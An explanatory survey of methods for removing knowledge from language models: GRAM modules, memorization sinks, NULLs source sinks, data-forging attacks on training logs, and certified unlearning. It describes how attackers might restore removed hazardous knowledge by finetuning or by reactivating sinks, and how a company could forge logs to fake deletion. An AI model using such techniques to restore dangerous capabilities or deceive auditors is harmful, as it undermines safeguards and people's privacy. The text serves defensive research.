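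A developer who publishes a model's weights would have to delete the restricted modules first, because anyone who downloads the model can switch on whatever it contains. AE Studio (2026), the company that led the work on GRAM, announced that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named modular training among the methods that may make published models safer. In the announcement, AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, claimed that the released model behaved as if it had never learned the dangerous information, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. His claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because these attackers had only half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computation could partly restore the knowledge, as they could in a filtered model.

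A model can also acquire missing knowledge without any training. In the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' announcement, a reader asked whether removal would still help once models can work out what they lack or learn it from text in the prompt. Someone replied that a company hosting the model could watch for users who paste in huge amounts of virology text, and that processing it all would at least require more computation from the attacker. This seems right for hosted models, but nobody can monitor copies that people run on their own machines.

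### When GRAM is worth the trouble

If the labels are good, LoRA adapters on a filtered base are a strong alternative to GRAM. In the experiment with four realistic domains, they did about as well as GRAM on general text and retained domains and slightly better on forgetting, both before and after finetuning. Like GRAM, they need one main training run. They also have an advantage the scores don't measure, which is that the base never trains on text labelled as restricted, so deleting an adapter restores the filtered model exactly. GRAM can't guarantee this while its core learns from any of the restricted batches.

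Adapters are also more flexible. A developer who holds the virology papers out of pretraining can decide later whether to train one adapter on all of them or separate ones for human and animal viruses. With GRAM, the developer has to choose the domains before the expensive part of training begins.

The difference between the two methods comes from when the model trains on the restricted text, during pretraining or afterwards, and has little to do with the shape of the module. At 100 million weights, GRAM worked about equally well with LoRA adapters in place of its small MLPs, and small MLPs on a frozen filtered base worked about as well as LoRA. GRAFT combines the two ideas by routing gradients into adapters after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tests this on models with up to 8 billion weights and finds a similar effect in one with 32 billion.

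In an earlier abstract for the same project, Roland and colleagues claimed that their method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The July paper treats the two as roughly equal in its main experiment and claims an advantage for GRAM only when labels are missing or several domains are switched on at once. Roland and colleagues stress that the evidence for each advantage comes from a single experiment.

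Missing labels are the better reason to choose GRAM, because deleting an adapter can't remove virology that a filtered base model has already learned from unlabelled papers. The case for combining modules depends on how many combinations a developer needs. If a few customers need both virology and nuclear physics, training one more adapter on both would take little compute, but training one for every combination quickly becomes impractical when there are dozens of domains and customers' needs are unpredictable. Adapter systems can also switch on only some of what a user may access. *AC-LoRA*, a design for company chatbots, keeps a separate adapter for each restricted dataset and selects those that are both permitted and relevant to the question.

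GRAM might also outperform a small adapter if the restricted text made up much more than 1% of the training data, since the adapter may be too small to hold everything a long second phase of training could teach it. Roland and colleagues did not test this. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation (see "Obstacles to reliable removal in all these designs"). Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

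## Memorization sinks: separating repeated text from general skill

GRAM's modules separate subjects that a developer can name in advance. A publisher or patient may only object that a model can recite a particular text word for word. Language models often memorise text that appears many times in their training data, but they also learn grammar, style and vocabulary from it. A developer would like to remove the exact wording and keep that general skill.

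*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar method, example-tied dropout, to image classifiers. Some neurons are always on, and each training image also switches on a small fixed set of extra neurons. After training, the researchers switch off all the extra neurons. To create examples that the network could only memorise, they gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the full network repeated the wrong label for 99.3% of these images, compared with 3.1% without the extra neurons. That is close to the rate expected by chance, which would be about 1.9% if the network made mistakes as often as it did on new images and spread them evenly over the nine wrong labels. Switching off the extra neurons also raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%.

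Wrong labels are probably an easy case because they conflict with the rest of the data. For most of the time the network was memorising them, their gradients pointed almost directly against those from the correctly labelled images. A repeated news article doesn't conflict with other English text in this way.

### Cutting memorised text out after training

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested how much harder natural text is to remove. They trained a language model with 344 million weights on 20,000 different children's stories, plus 100 stories that appeared 128 times each. For comparison, they trained another model with random strings of tokens attached to the repeated stories.

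They then used two methods to find the neurons that stored the repeated text. Pruning learns a mask that switches neurons off, with a penalty that keeps the number switched off small. Integrated gradients scales each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the prediction. In both cases, the researchers switched off the highest-scoring neurons in each layer. The loss should rise on the repeated text but stay the same on new stories.

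Both methods damaged the model more when the repeated text was natural. The difference was largest for integrated gradients, which removed the random strings very effectively with little damage but struggled to remove the stories. This fits the conclusion of *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) that verbatim memorisation is hard to prevent because it is entangled with general language modelling. Still, both methods switch off whole neurons, so a method that changes individual weights might do better.

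### Why training mixes memorisation with general skill

Ghosal and colleagues also prove that gradient descent does not fully separate memorised text from general skill in a very simple network with two linear layers. Each text activates some features that carry meaning and some that only identify the text. The memorised text's identifying features don't overlap with those of any other text, so the network could store the text there, and an engineer could later erase it without affecting anything else.

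Earlier mathematical work shows that, from a suitable starting point and with infinitely small steps, such a network ends up with the smallest weights that fit the data, measured by the sum of their squares. This favours spreading a change over many weights. Suppose the memorised text activates one identifying feature and four meaningful ones, each at strength 1. All five weights start at 0, and the output has to rise by 1. Changing only the identifying feature's weight costs 1² = 1. Changing all five weights by 0.2 has the same effect on the output and costs 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. Training therefore prefers to alter weights that other texts also use. (The example leaves out the need to keep predicting the other texts correctly, which limits how far those weights can move.)

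The proof assumes that the meaningful features can fit all the other texts perfectly with only small weights, and that memorising the text requires a fairly large change in the output. It also assumes that the network can spread this change thinly over the meaningful features, so it leaves open the key question of whether this is true for real text. Even if these assumptions hold, the theorem only rules out complete separation. It doesn't establish how much of the memorised text ends up in shared weights.

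### The case against strict gradient masking

One remedy is to use gradient routing to separate memorisation from general skill during training. Ghosal and colleagues found two problems with a strict version of this, in which repeated stories could change only one group of MLP neurons (the memorisation neurons) and all other stories could change only the rest (the general neurons). Every neuron took part in the forward pass.

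First, the general neurons lost useful training. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and was clearly worse at predicting new stories, even before the researchers removed anything. But their data exaggerates this problem. The repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 examples the model processed, so the general neurons missed 39% of the training. By comparison, the biology articles in the SGTM experiment on Wikipedia made up only 3.7% of the tokens.

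The second problem is co-adaptation. Removing the memorisation neurons made the model worse at predicting new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. Suppose the correct output for a new story is 6, and the memorisation neurons, which are also active, contribute 2. The general neurons learn to contribute the other 4. Deleting the memorisation neurons leaves an output of 4, even though training on ordinary stories never changed them.

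A second theorem describes this in a two-layer linear network whose first layer stays fixed. Let f_d be the model after deletion and f̂ a model that never trained on the memorised text. If N steps on other texts have followed the last step on the memorised one, then

‖f_d(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≥ N · γ · (1 − γ)^N · c² · ‖x‖

where γ is the step size and c is the smallest similarity between any two texts, which must be above zero. Deleting the neurons therefore doesn't recover the model that retraining would have produced, even though the memorised text never updated the general neurons.

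Ghosal and colleagues say their analysis also predicts that co-adaptation increases with training, as it did in their experiment. The formula supports this only up to a certain number of steps. With γ = 0.01, the factor N · γ · (1 − γ)^N is about 0.37 after 100 steps but 0.0004 after 1,000. The true difference may well keep growing, but by then the theorem guarantees only a very small one.

Their experiment also separates neurons more strictly than the original use of gradient routing in language models, where the removable neurons learned from ordinary stories too. So it is better evidence against splitting neurons completely into two groups than against gradient routing in general.

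### How later designs respond

Shilov and colleagues address co-adaptation in SGTM by switching off the weights reserved for the forget set whenever the model trains on labelled retain data, so the other weights have to learn to work without them. This may not eliminate co-adaptation, because most of the retain data is unlabelled and trains the model with every weight active.

In GRAM, Roland and colleagues address co-adaptation by varying which modules are on. The core trains on general text, sometimes alone and sometimes with one randomly chosen module, so it learns to work with or without a module.

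*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a similar idea to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts in a mixture-of-experts model. On general data, the method sets the router's scores for those experts to minus infinity, so only the original experts process that data. According to the paper, this should also make hazardous knowledge already in the original experts decay.

The lost training signal is harder to deal with. GRAM recovers part of it by training the core on some of the restricted text, but this makes removal less complete. SGTM never trains the general weights on labelled forget data. The lost signal matters less to a developer who wants to remove biology than it did to Ghosal and colleagues, because much of it is biology. Their objection is strongest when the text to remove is the same kind as the text to keep.

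Shilov and colleagues have some contrary evidence. They tested a looser version of SGTM that they say closely resembles memorization sinks, and it removed biology less well than full SGTM at any given retain loss. This isn't a very good test of sinks, though, because all the biology articles shared one group of removable neurons, whereas sinks rely on different texts using different neurons. Biology articles also teach many of the same facts, so they would keep reinforcing those facts in the shared weights.

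### How a memorization sink works

In Ghosal and colleagues' own design, the general neurons learn from every text. These neurons make up 70% of each MLP layer and are always on, while the other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each text has an identifier that seeds a random choice of which 30% of the pool to switch on, so the same text activates the same sinks every time it appears.

In a layer with 4,096 neurons, about 2,867 are always on and the other 1,229 are sinks. Each story switches on about 369 of the sinks. Because there are far fewer sinks than stories, stories share them, and any two stories have about 30% of their sinks in common. After training, the researchers switch off all the sinks.

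The shared neurons can memorise a story too. The method relies on interference, in which training on one text partly undoes what the network memorised from another. Suppose the network trains alternately on stories A and B, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how well it has memorised each. Each time it trains on a story, that story's score moves halfway to 1. With sinks, half of each gain goes to the shared neurons and half to the story's own sinks. Training on one story also erases half of what the shared neurons have memorised of the other, but doesn't affect the other story's sinks.

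| Step | Story | A in an ordinary network | A in shared neurons | A in its sinks | B in shared neurons | B in its sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | A | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 4 | B | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 5 | A | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 6 | B | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

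The ordinary network repeatedly memorises A and then loses half of it. With sinks, the network keeps the part of A stored in the sinks, so each repetition leaves less to learn and the shared neurons get smaller updates. Training on B still erases some of A from the shared neurons. If training kept alternating between the two stories, the amount of A in the shared neurons would eventually fall to zero. The shared neurons retain general skill because both stories use the same grammar, so every training step reinforces it.

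Ghosal and colleagues observed something like this when they repeated one story every 40 training steps. The loss on that story kept swinging in the ordinary model, while in the model with sinks it swung less and was lower. In their experiment with 100 repeated stories, the loss on those stories with the sinks off began to rise late in training, as if the shared neurons were gradually losing what they had memorised.

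Their theory puts bounds on where the memorised text ends up. If it appears k times in N steps, and each sink is active for a fraction p of the other texts, then its score for the correct next token satisfies

score from shared neurons ≤ γ · [k(1 − c_min) − (N − k) · ε · c_min]

score from sinks ≥ γ · [k(1 − c_max) − (N − k) · p · ε · c_max]

Here ε measures how similar the texts' activations are, and c_min and c_max are the lowest and highest probabilities that the model can give any token. In each bracket, the first term is what the repetitions add, and the second is what the other texts take away. Since p multiplies only what the sinks lose, a small p protects them. In the experiments, p = 0.3 worked best, and isolation broke down at 0.7.

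The theory assumes that the next token in the memorised text is never the right next token for any other text. But different texts often continue in the same way, so other texts may reinforce parts of a memorised one instead of erasing it. Experiments in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* (Panwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that the process is more complicated. How recently a model had trained on a text didn't by itself determine whether the model had memorised that text, and models memorised different parts of a mixed dataset in separate bursts. Interference may explain why sinks help, but it probably doesn't fully explain memorisation.

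### Results in larger models

In the experiment with 100 repeated stories, an ordinary model's loss on those stories fell almost to zero. Turning off the sinks in the model trained with them raised its loss on the stories to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. With the sinks off, it predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Turning off the sinks also gave a better balance between forgetting the repeated stories and damaging general performance than pruning or integrated gradients did.

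Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. The data was nearly all general web text, but it also included 5,000 children's stories that were repeated during training. Children's stories were otherwise rare in the data, so repeating them made the models better at predicting new ones. A developer might repeat a small collection of medical or legal text for the same reason.

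The researchers compared three kinds of training. Ordinary training used the repeated stories without sinks, and the model's loss on them was about 200 times lower than on new stories. Deduplication used each story only once, which reduces memorisation but gives the model less practice with stories. The third kind used the repeated stories with sinks.

With the sinks off, the gap between the model's loss on repeated stories and its loss on new ones was at least 50% smaller than after ordinary training. On new stories, the model did as well as one trained ordinarily and at least as well as one trained on deduplicated data. It had therefore kept what the repetitions taught it about stories in general while losing much of the exact wording. Strict gradient masking had failed to do this in the smaller experiment.

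These training runs are short for models of this size. The larger model trained on little more than one token per weight, compared with about 20 in Roland and colleagues' scaling experiments. Longer training would give interference more time to wear down the shared neurons, but it might also include more repetitions. In the smaller setting, bigger models had a better balance between forgetting and general performance. Small models lost more general skill, probably because they have fewer neurons to spare.

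### When the identifiers are wrong

The method depends on recognising a text each time it appears. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on the small dataset by giving repeated stories a random wrong identifier some of the time. Isolation still worked well with errors in up to 10% of repetitions, but was much less effective at 50%. For a story that appears 128 times, a 10% error rate switches on the wrong sinks about 13 times, and a 50% rate does so 64 times. The story's own sinks then learn less, leaving more for the shared neurons to memorise.

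Random errors may be easier to tolerate than the ones a real developer would face. In the larger experiments, the identifier was a hash, a number computed from all the tokens in the document. Exact copies get the same number, but changing a single word normally changes it. If 100 websites publish the same news article with different headlines, the copies could switch on 100 different sets of sinks, and the network would treat each copy as a new text. A developer would first have to group the near-copies, and Ghosal and colleagues leave how to do that efficiently to later work.

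### What the remaining gap means for privacy

Closing half of the loss gap does reduce memorisation, but not nearly enough to support a privacy claim. If the loss is 1.6 on new stories and 0.008 on memorised ones, which is 200 times lower, closing half of the gap raises the loss on memorised stories to about 0.8. The typical probability of the right token then falls from 0.99 to 0.45, while a model that had never trained on the story would give it about 0.20. Someone who measures the loss could still tell fairly easily that the story was in the training data.

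Recitation is harder to judge because the average loss doesn't show which stories the model can still recite. If the loss were spread evenly, the chance of generating an exact 50-token passage would fall from about 67% to less than one in a quadrillion. But the average would be the same if the model had forgotten half of the stories and could still recite the other half. If the stories were medical records, the people in that second half would have no protection. Ghosal and colleagues didn't attack their models to see what an adversary could extract, though they call this an important next step. They also didn't report a relearning test, which could show whether a little finetuning brings back the exact wording.

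Their experiments remove everything in the sinks at once. This suits a developer who doesn't want a model to recite any of its training data, but it doesn't let one person withdraw a single document while the rest stay available. Switching off only that document's sinks would also disable about 30% of each other document's sinks. The group suggests assigning identifiers by subject or source instead, and *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to whole sources (see "NULLs: switching off individual sources in a language model").

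## NULLs: switching off individual sources in a language model

Memorization sinks can remove verbatim memory of every training text at once, but when a publisher withdraws an archive, only that archive needs to be removed. In June 2026 the same three researchers, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, published a version that can switch off one source and leave the others on. They call it NULLs, for natively unlearnable large language models, and tested it on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a separate source.

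### How a source gets its sinks

Each MLP layer in the Wikipedia model has 500 backbone neurons, which are active for all text, and 8,000 sinks. Every article has a fixed set of 100 of these sinks. When the model trains on an article, the backbone and that article's sinks are active and learn. The other 7,900 sinks don't change.

The sets of sinks have to overlap, because giving every article 100 sinks of its own would take 600 million neurons per layer. With 8,000 sinks per layer, the average sink belongs to about 75,000 articles, and only the combination of sinks is unique to each article.

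Suppose the sets are random. Each of article B's sinks then has a 1 in 80 chance of also belonging to article A, so the expected number they share is

100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25

About 28% of pairs share no sinks, and about 4% share more than three. The researchers report an overlap ratio of 0.013, which is what random sets would give. In the earlier experiments with memorization sinks, any two stories shared about 30% of their sinks.

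The small overlap is meant to protect what the sinks store. In one pass through Wikipedia, about 75,000 articles change each sink, while all 6 million change the backbone. Details that only one article contains should therefore survive much longer in its sinks than in the backbone ("Memorization sinks: separating repeated text from general skill" explains these dynamics).

### Choosing and disabling sinks after training

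The pool in NULLs stays in use after training, unlike the one in memorization sinks, because it now holds knowledge that users want. A user's prompt has no source label, so the system has to find the most relevant source. It averages the token representations of each source's training text into one list of numbers, the source's embedding. It then embeds the prompt in the same way and activates the sinks of the source with the most similar embedding.

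To disable an article, the operator removes it from the list of choices. A prompt that would have activated that article's sinks then activates the sinks of the next-closest article. This requires no training and no access to the rest of the data.

Switching off an article also leaves its sinks in the model. The operator could set all 100 to zero, which would remove 1.25 of article B's sinks on average and probably do no harm. But after 55 such deletions, about half of the pool would be gone, since (79/80)^55 ≈ 0.5. With millions of sources, the operator therefore has to leave the weights alone and never activate that combination again.

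That may be good enough for a company that hosts its own model. But someone with a copy of the weights and the list of sink assignments could switch the article back on. Even without the list, they might be able to train a mask on a few passages from the article to find a combination that works.

### Removing a Wikipedia article

The researchers tested models with about 1 billion weights. To measure a model's knowledge of an article, they used fill-in-the-blank prompts and a score called the truth ratio, which is higher when the model assigns more probability to the true answer than to false ones. They compared the model with the article's sinks on, the same model with the next-closest article's sinks on, and a model retrained without the article.

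They sorted the facts in the removed articles into three groups. Unique facts were those the retrained model no longer knew. It still knew shared facts, which other articles also contain, and inferred facts, which it could apparently work out from the rest of its training data. Disabling an article's sinks removed the unique facts and kept the shared and inferred ones, closely matching the retrained model in all three groups.

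This test is demanding because a method that made the model worse at the whole subject would fail on the shared facts. The scores are averages, though, so the model could still give some unique facts about a particular person. Passing also depends on the system finding the right article. In at least some of the experiments, the researchers activated the correct article's sinks directly. A deployed model would have to pick that article out of 6 million, perhaps from a single short question, and a wrong choice would leave it without the article's details even if nobody had asked to remove them.

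### Where shared facts are stored

NULLs assumes that information specific to one source collects in that source's sinks, while information common to many sources collects in the backbone. The Wikipedia results support the first assumption better than the second. When the researchers disabled an article, the model used the sinks of the next-closest article, which probably covers a similar subject and may contain the same facts. A shared fact could therefore have survived in those sinks rather than in the backbone. Activating the sinks of an unrelated article instead would help distinguish these explanations.

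Where a shared fact is stored makes little difference if one of its two sources withdraws. Suppose two articles, A and B, both give the year a bridge opened, and the model's score for the right year has to rise from 0 to 1. Each training step raises the backbone's contribution and that of the active sinks by the same amount. The backbone's contribution is then always equal to those of the two sets of sinks added together. If each set ends up contributing s, the backbone contributes 2s, and for either article

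2s + s = 1

Each set of sinks contributes 1/3 and the backbone 2/3. If A withdraws, the prompt activates B's sinks and the score is still 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. A model retrained without A would also score 1, with half coming from the backbone and half from B's sinks. The fact should survive because B still states it.

If B also withdraws, a retrained model would learn nothing about the bridge, but the backbone in this example would still contribute 2/3. If n articles state the fact, the backbone's share is n/(n + 1).

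| Articles that state the fact | Share in the backbone | Share in each article's sinks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/11 |
| 100 | 100/101 | 1/101 |

The example leaves out interference from other text. If only one article states a fact, this interference has to erase the half that the backbone learned. But if 100 articles state it, training on each one restores some of what the other text erased. Facts repeated across many withdrawn sources should therefore be the hardest to remove.

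The Wikipedia results concern individual articles, so they don't show what would happen if a developer disabled many articles that repeat each other. The developer would have to do this if a newspaper withdrew its whole archive and each article had been treated as a separate source. Copies of one news report on many websites would cause the same problem if each website counted as its own source.

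### Deciding what counts as a source

The developer can avoid this by treating the whole newspaper as one source, so that all its articles use the same sinks. But then nobody can remove a single article without disabling the rest. The researchers suggest that developers might define sources by publisher or author to handle copyright requests, and by document to handle privacy requests. Different parts of the training data could use different definitions, but the developer has to choose them before training starts.

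How to handle a removal request that doesn't match one of these sources is still an open problem. If 40 Wikipedia articles mention a woman who wants her personal data erased, disabling only the article about her leaves her data in the other 39. Disabling all 40 would also remove a lot of unrelated information. The same limitation applies to FlexOlmo's experts, which data owners train separately, when a request concerns only part of an owner's data.

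### Removing the Harry Potter books

In a second experiment, the researchers treated all seven Harry Potter books as one source. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on 3.8 billion tokens from the books and C4, a large collection of web text. They divided the web text by meaning into 5,000 clusters, and each cluster had its own sinks. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the web text alone.

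With the books' sinks off, the model matched the retrained model in both its loss on the books and its truth ratio on 200 fill-in-the-blank prompts. It did better than the retrained model on both measures with the sinks on, so the sinks held knowledge the model could use both to predict exact passages and to answer reworded questions.

The researchers also gave the model the opening words of the first book. With the sinks on, it wrote about Hogwarts and Madame Maxime, neither of which was in the prompt. With them off, it wrote about a city council meeting. Neither continuation made much sense, which is unsurprising for a model trained on only about four tokens per weight.

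They then tried to recover the books in two ways. They first searched for strings of tokens that would make the model reproduce a passage, and divided the length of the passage by the length of the shortest string that worked. If the shortest string for a 50-token passage is 10 tokens, the ratio is 5. A higher ratio means the model has memorised more. With the sinks off, the ratios were comparable to those of the retrained model.

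The second was a relearning test. The researchers finetuned the model on part of the books and measured its loss on another part. With the sinks off, the loss fell about as fast as it did in the retrained model. They ran the same test on an ordinary transformer after NPO (negative preference optimisation), a post-training unlearning method that lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten. Finetuning reversed NPO's effect within 10 steps.

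This is the best evidence that the backbone keeps little of what is specific to a source. However, the retrained model also learned from whatever the web text contains about Harry Potter, so a model that matches it may still hold information about him. Both attacks also left the books' sinks off, but an attacker with the weights could try to turn them on.

### How many sinks the model needs

The researchers trained models on a quarter of Wikipedia to see how the pool of sinks affects removal. First they kept the number of sinks per article fixed and made the pool smaller, so that articles shared more of their sinks. The models retained less about each article when its sinks were on, because other articles overwrote more of it. With the sinks off, the models were slightly further from the retrained model, so a little more source-specific knowledge had leaked into the backbone.

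Next, the researchers gave each article more sinks and enlarged the pool in proportion to keep the overlap fixed. With 50 sinks per article, the truth ratio was about 1, so the model hardly preferred true answers to false ones. With 250, the ratio was about 5.8. The number of sinks had no consistent effect on what the model knew after removal. The researchers conclude that pool size mainly determines how much the model learns about each source, and has less effect on how well that knowledge can be removed.

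GRAM shows a similar pattern. Using a model with 200 million weights, Roland and colleagues compared two ways of combining several batches into one update. One let gradients from general text mix with those meant for a module, and the other kept them apart. Keeping them apart raised the retain score from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the forget score, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. They suspect that mixing in general text had diluted what each module learned about its own subject, but they ran the comparison only once.

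A model also seems to need a minimum amount of space to store details. *LACUNA* (2026), a test for unlearning methods, confined personal data to a chosen share of the weights in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Neither model memorised enough of the data when that share was 1% or 2%. At 5% both memorised enough, though much less than with unrestricted training. An article's sinks in the NULLs model make up only about 1.2% of the MLP neurons, but this figure isn't directly comparable with LACUNA's, because NULLs also lets the backbone learn from the article.

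### General ability and costs

The researchers compared NULLs with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of weights. The two scored about the same on questions about facts specific to Wikipedia articles and on four standard benchmarks. The last column of this table gives the approximate score from guessing.

| Benchmark | NULLs (%) | Ordinary transformer (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
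| ARC-Easy (school science) | 42.8 | 43.4 | 25 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 53.0 | 51.0 | 50 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 64.3 | 64.5 | 50 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 63.9 | 63.1 | 25 |
| Average | 56.0 | 55.5 | 37.5 |

NULLs scored 2 points higher on Winogrande, a gap about equal to the combined uncertainty of the two scores. On the other three benchmarks, the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in either score. But these are weak models, and both score close to chance on Winogrande, so the comparison might miss a loss of ability that would be obvious in a larger model. The researchers did not test models much above 1 billion weights.

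The design may save some computation because each token uses only 600 of the 8,500 neurons in an MLP layer, or about 7%, whereas an ordinary transformer uses all of them. A simple implementation would save nothing, because it computes every neuron and then multiplies the inactive ones by zero.

The list of source embeddings takes up extra memory. If each embedding has 2,000 two-byte numbers, 6 million of them take up 24 gigabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for the model's own weights. The system also has to search this list when it receives a prompt.

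A larger drawback for users is that the system activates only one source's sinks at a time. When a question compares two articles, the system can therefore draw on the details of at most one, even if both are still available. The researchers leave such questions to future work.

*BLUR* (2025) shows that mixed questions are also difficult for methods that unlearn after training. Its questions combined Harry Potter, which the models were meant to forget, with *The Lord of the Rings*, which they were meant to remember. For two of the five methods tested, more than half the answers contained no correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. NULLs might do better because it doesn't alter the remaining source's sinks, but only if the prompt's embedding leads to that source.

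Switching a source on and off could also help a developer measure what it contributes. Normally this means training a second model without the source. With NULLs, the developer could instead compare the same model's performance with the source's sinks on and off, and perhaps stop paying for data that makes no difference. The researchers propose this use but haven't shown that the estimates would be reliable.

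### Whether removable data should train the shared weights

Roland and colleagues published GRAM the following month and, in their announcement, called NULLs "a similar method developed concurrently". NULLs lets every source update the backbone freely, whereas GRAM limits how often restricted text can update the core, which is meant to isolate the restricted knowledge better. In the paper, they single out this difference as simple but potentially important.

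Their results suggest that the limit matters. In the experiment with children's stories, the forget score after finetuning was 0.97 when the core learned from every restricted batch, but 0.78 when it learned from none. Yet the NULLs model relearned the Harry Potter books no faster than a model that had never trained on them, which is surprising because these scores would lead one to expect its backbone to retain a lot about the books.

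The amount of restricted text may explain some of this. Four of GRAM's 48 topics were restricted, so they came up throughout the core's training. A single copy of the seven Harry Potter books, about 1.1 million words, would be less than 0.1% of the training tokens, so training on other text had far more opportunity to erase their details from the backbone. Another possible reason is that the NULLs model always trained with some sinks active, while GRAM's core often trained alone and had to store more itself. Neither explanation has been tested, and the GRAM paper's experiments don't include NULLs.

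GRAM and NULLs also have different purposes. GRAM removes a few broad subjects, and about 99% of the text in its realistic experiments was general text that nobody planned to remove. In a NULLs model, any source might be withdrawn, so the backbone would have nothing to learn from if removable text were kept from training it.

As a compromise, a NULLs model could let each source train the backbone only some of the time. Roland and colleagues recommend something similar for GRAM, where the core learns from 30% to 50% of the restricted batches. Facts found in many sources would still reach the backbone often, and it might keep less from any single source. But it would also learn general skills more slowly, and it is unclear whether the better isolation would be worth that.

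## Obstacles to reliable removal in all these designs

The researchers who built these networks knew which data had trained which weights, and most of them could compare their results with a retrained model. Someone who asks a company to remove her data lacks that knowledge and cannot make that comparison, so she has to trust that the company deleted the right module and that no other part of the model learned from her data.

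### Why the weights can't prove removal

Inspecting a model's weights wouldn't show whether a company had removed someone's data, because different datasets can produce the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two people who contributed identical records. If one withdraws, the other's copy could have produced exactly the same model, so no one can tell from the weights whose record the company used.

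A training log seems more convincing. The company saves checkpoints during training and lists the batch of records used in each step. A verifier then repeats some of the steps and checks that each one leads to the next checkpoint. The results may not match exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers, so the verifier has to allow a small difference.

Thudi and colleagues point out that a company can exploit this tolerance by forging the log. A training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. Suppose, for some weight, the gradient is 1 for the woman's record and 5 for the other record in the batch, which gives an average of 3. Two other people's records with gradients of 2 and 4 have the same average. Without changing the model, the company can list those two in the log instead and claim that it never used hers.

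A real network has many weights to match at once, but large batches make this easier because their averages vary less. If σ² is the total variance of the gradient for single records, the average over b records differs from its expected value by more than η with probability at most

σ² / (b · η²)

Two batches that both fall within η of the expected value are within 2η of each other. Making the batches 100 times larger lowers the upper limit on the probability that a batch falls outside η by a factor of 100. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues drew random batches without the chosen record and kept the one that came closest. The forged steps missed the logged checkpoints by less than 0.0001, and by about 0.000001 with suitably large batches. They conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is that it ran a particular algorithm that outsiders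 can check.

Later work suggests forgers are easier to catch than this implies. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the weights differ when someone honestly repeats a training step. The errors from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who knows the normal level of error could reject the forged steps. Other researchers had proposed tolerating no error, but Suliman and colleagues object that this requires the original hardware and software, which often aren't available.

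In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, the volume of data points that could stand in for a given record shrinks roughly as ε^((d−r)/2). Here ε is the tolerance, d is how many numbers make up a data point, and r depends on how the model's gradients vary with the data. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times tighter reduces the volume by a factor of 10 billion. They infer that forged data would have to look unusual, and that statistical tests could detect it. This helps more against a forger who invents data than against Thudi and colleagues' attack, which uses only real training records. To catch that attack, the verifier has to rely on the size of the error, which a better search might reduce.

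Cryptography may eventually provide stronger checks. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and includes defences against two known ways of forging batches.

With FlexOlmo, a data owner such as a hospital trains its own expert and never gives anyone its text, so it doesn't have to trust the operator not to have used that text elsewhere in the model. The benchmark scores that FlexOlmo's developers report don't measure this advantage. With GRAM, SGTM or NULLs, the developer holds all the data and decides which weights each document trains. The developer can easily demonstrate that it deleted a module, but it would also have to show that the module's documents didn't train the rest of the network more than the design allows.

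### What a certificate costs

A certificate of removal is a mathematical guarantee about the procedure, usually stated as the ε and δ bounds on how far the result can differ from a model trained without the data. In 2020, Guo and colleagues provided such certificates for linear models. The loss of a suitable linear model is convex, or shaped like a bowl. Deleting a record moves the bottom of the bowl slightly, and one step calculated using the curvature brings the model close to the new bottom. Random noise added during training hides the remaining error. This argument doesn't apply to a deep network, because its loss has many low points.

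Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, found a method that works for any loss. The crudest version shrinks the list of weights to a maximum length C and then adds random noise to every weight, with variance

8C² · ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

If C is 20, ε is 1 and δ is one in 100,000, the noise has a standard deviation of about 194. In a network with 20,000 weights and a weight vector of length 20, a typical weight is about 0.14, so the noise would leave nothing useful.

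Their main method spreads the noise over many steps. Each step trains the model on the retain set, limits the size of the update and adds some noise. Since these steps never use the forget set, each one further obscures any information from that set left in the weights. The company then finetunes the model normally to restore its performance.

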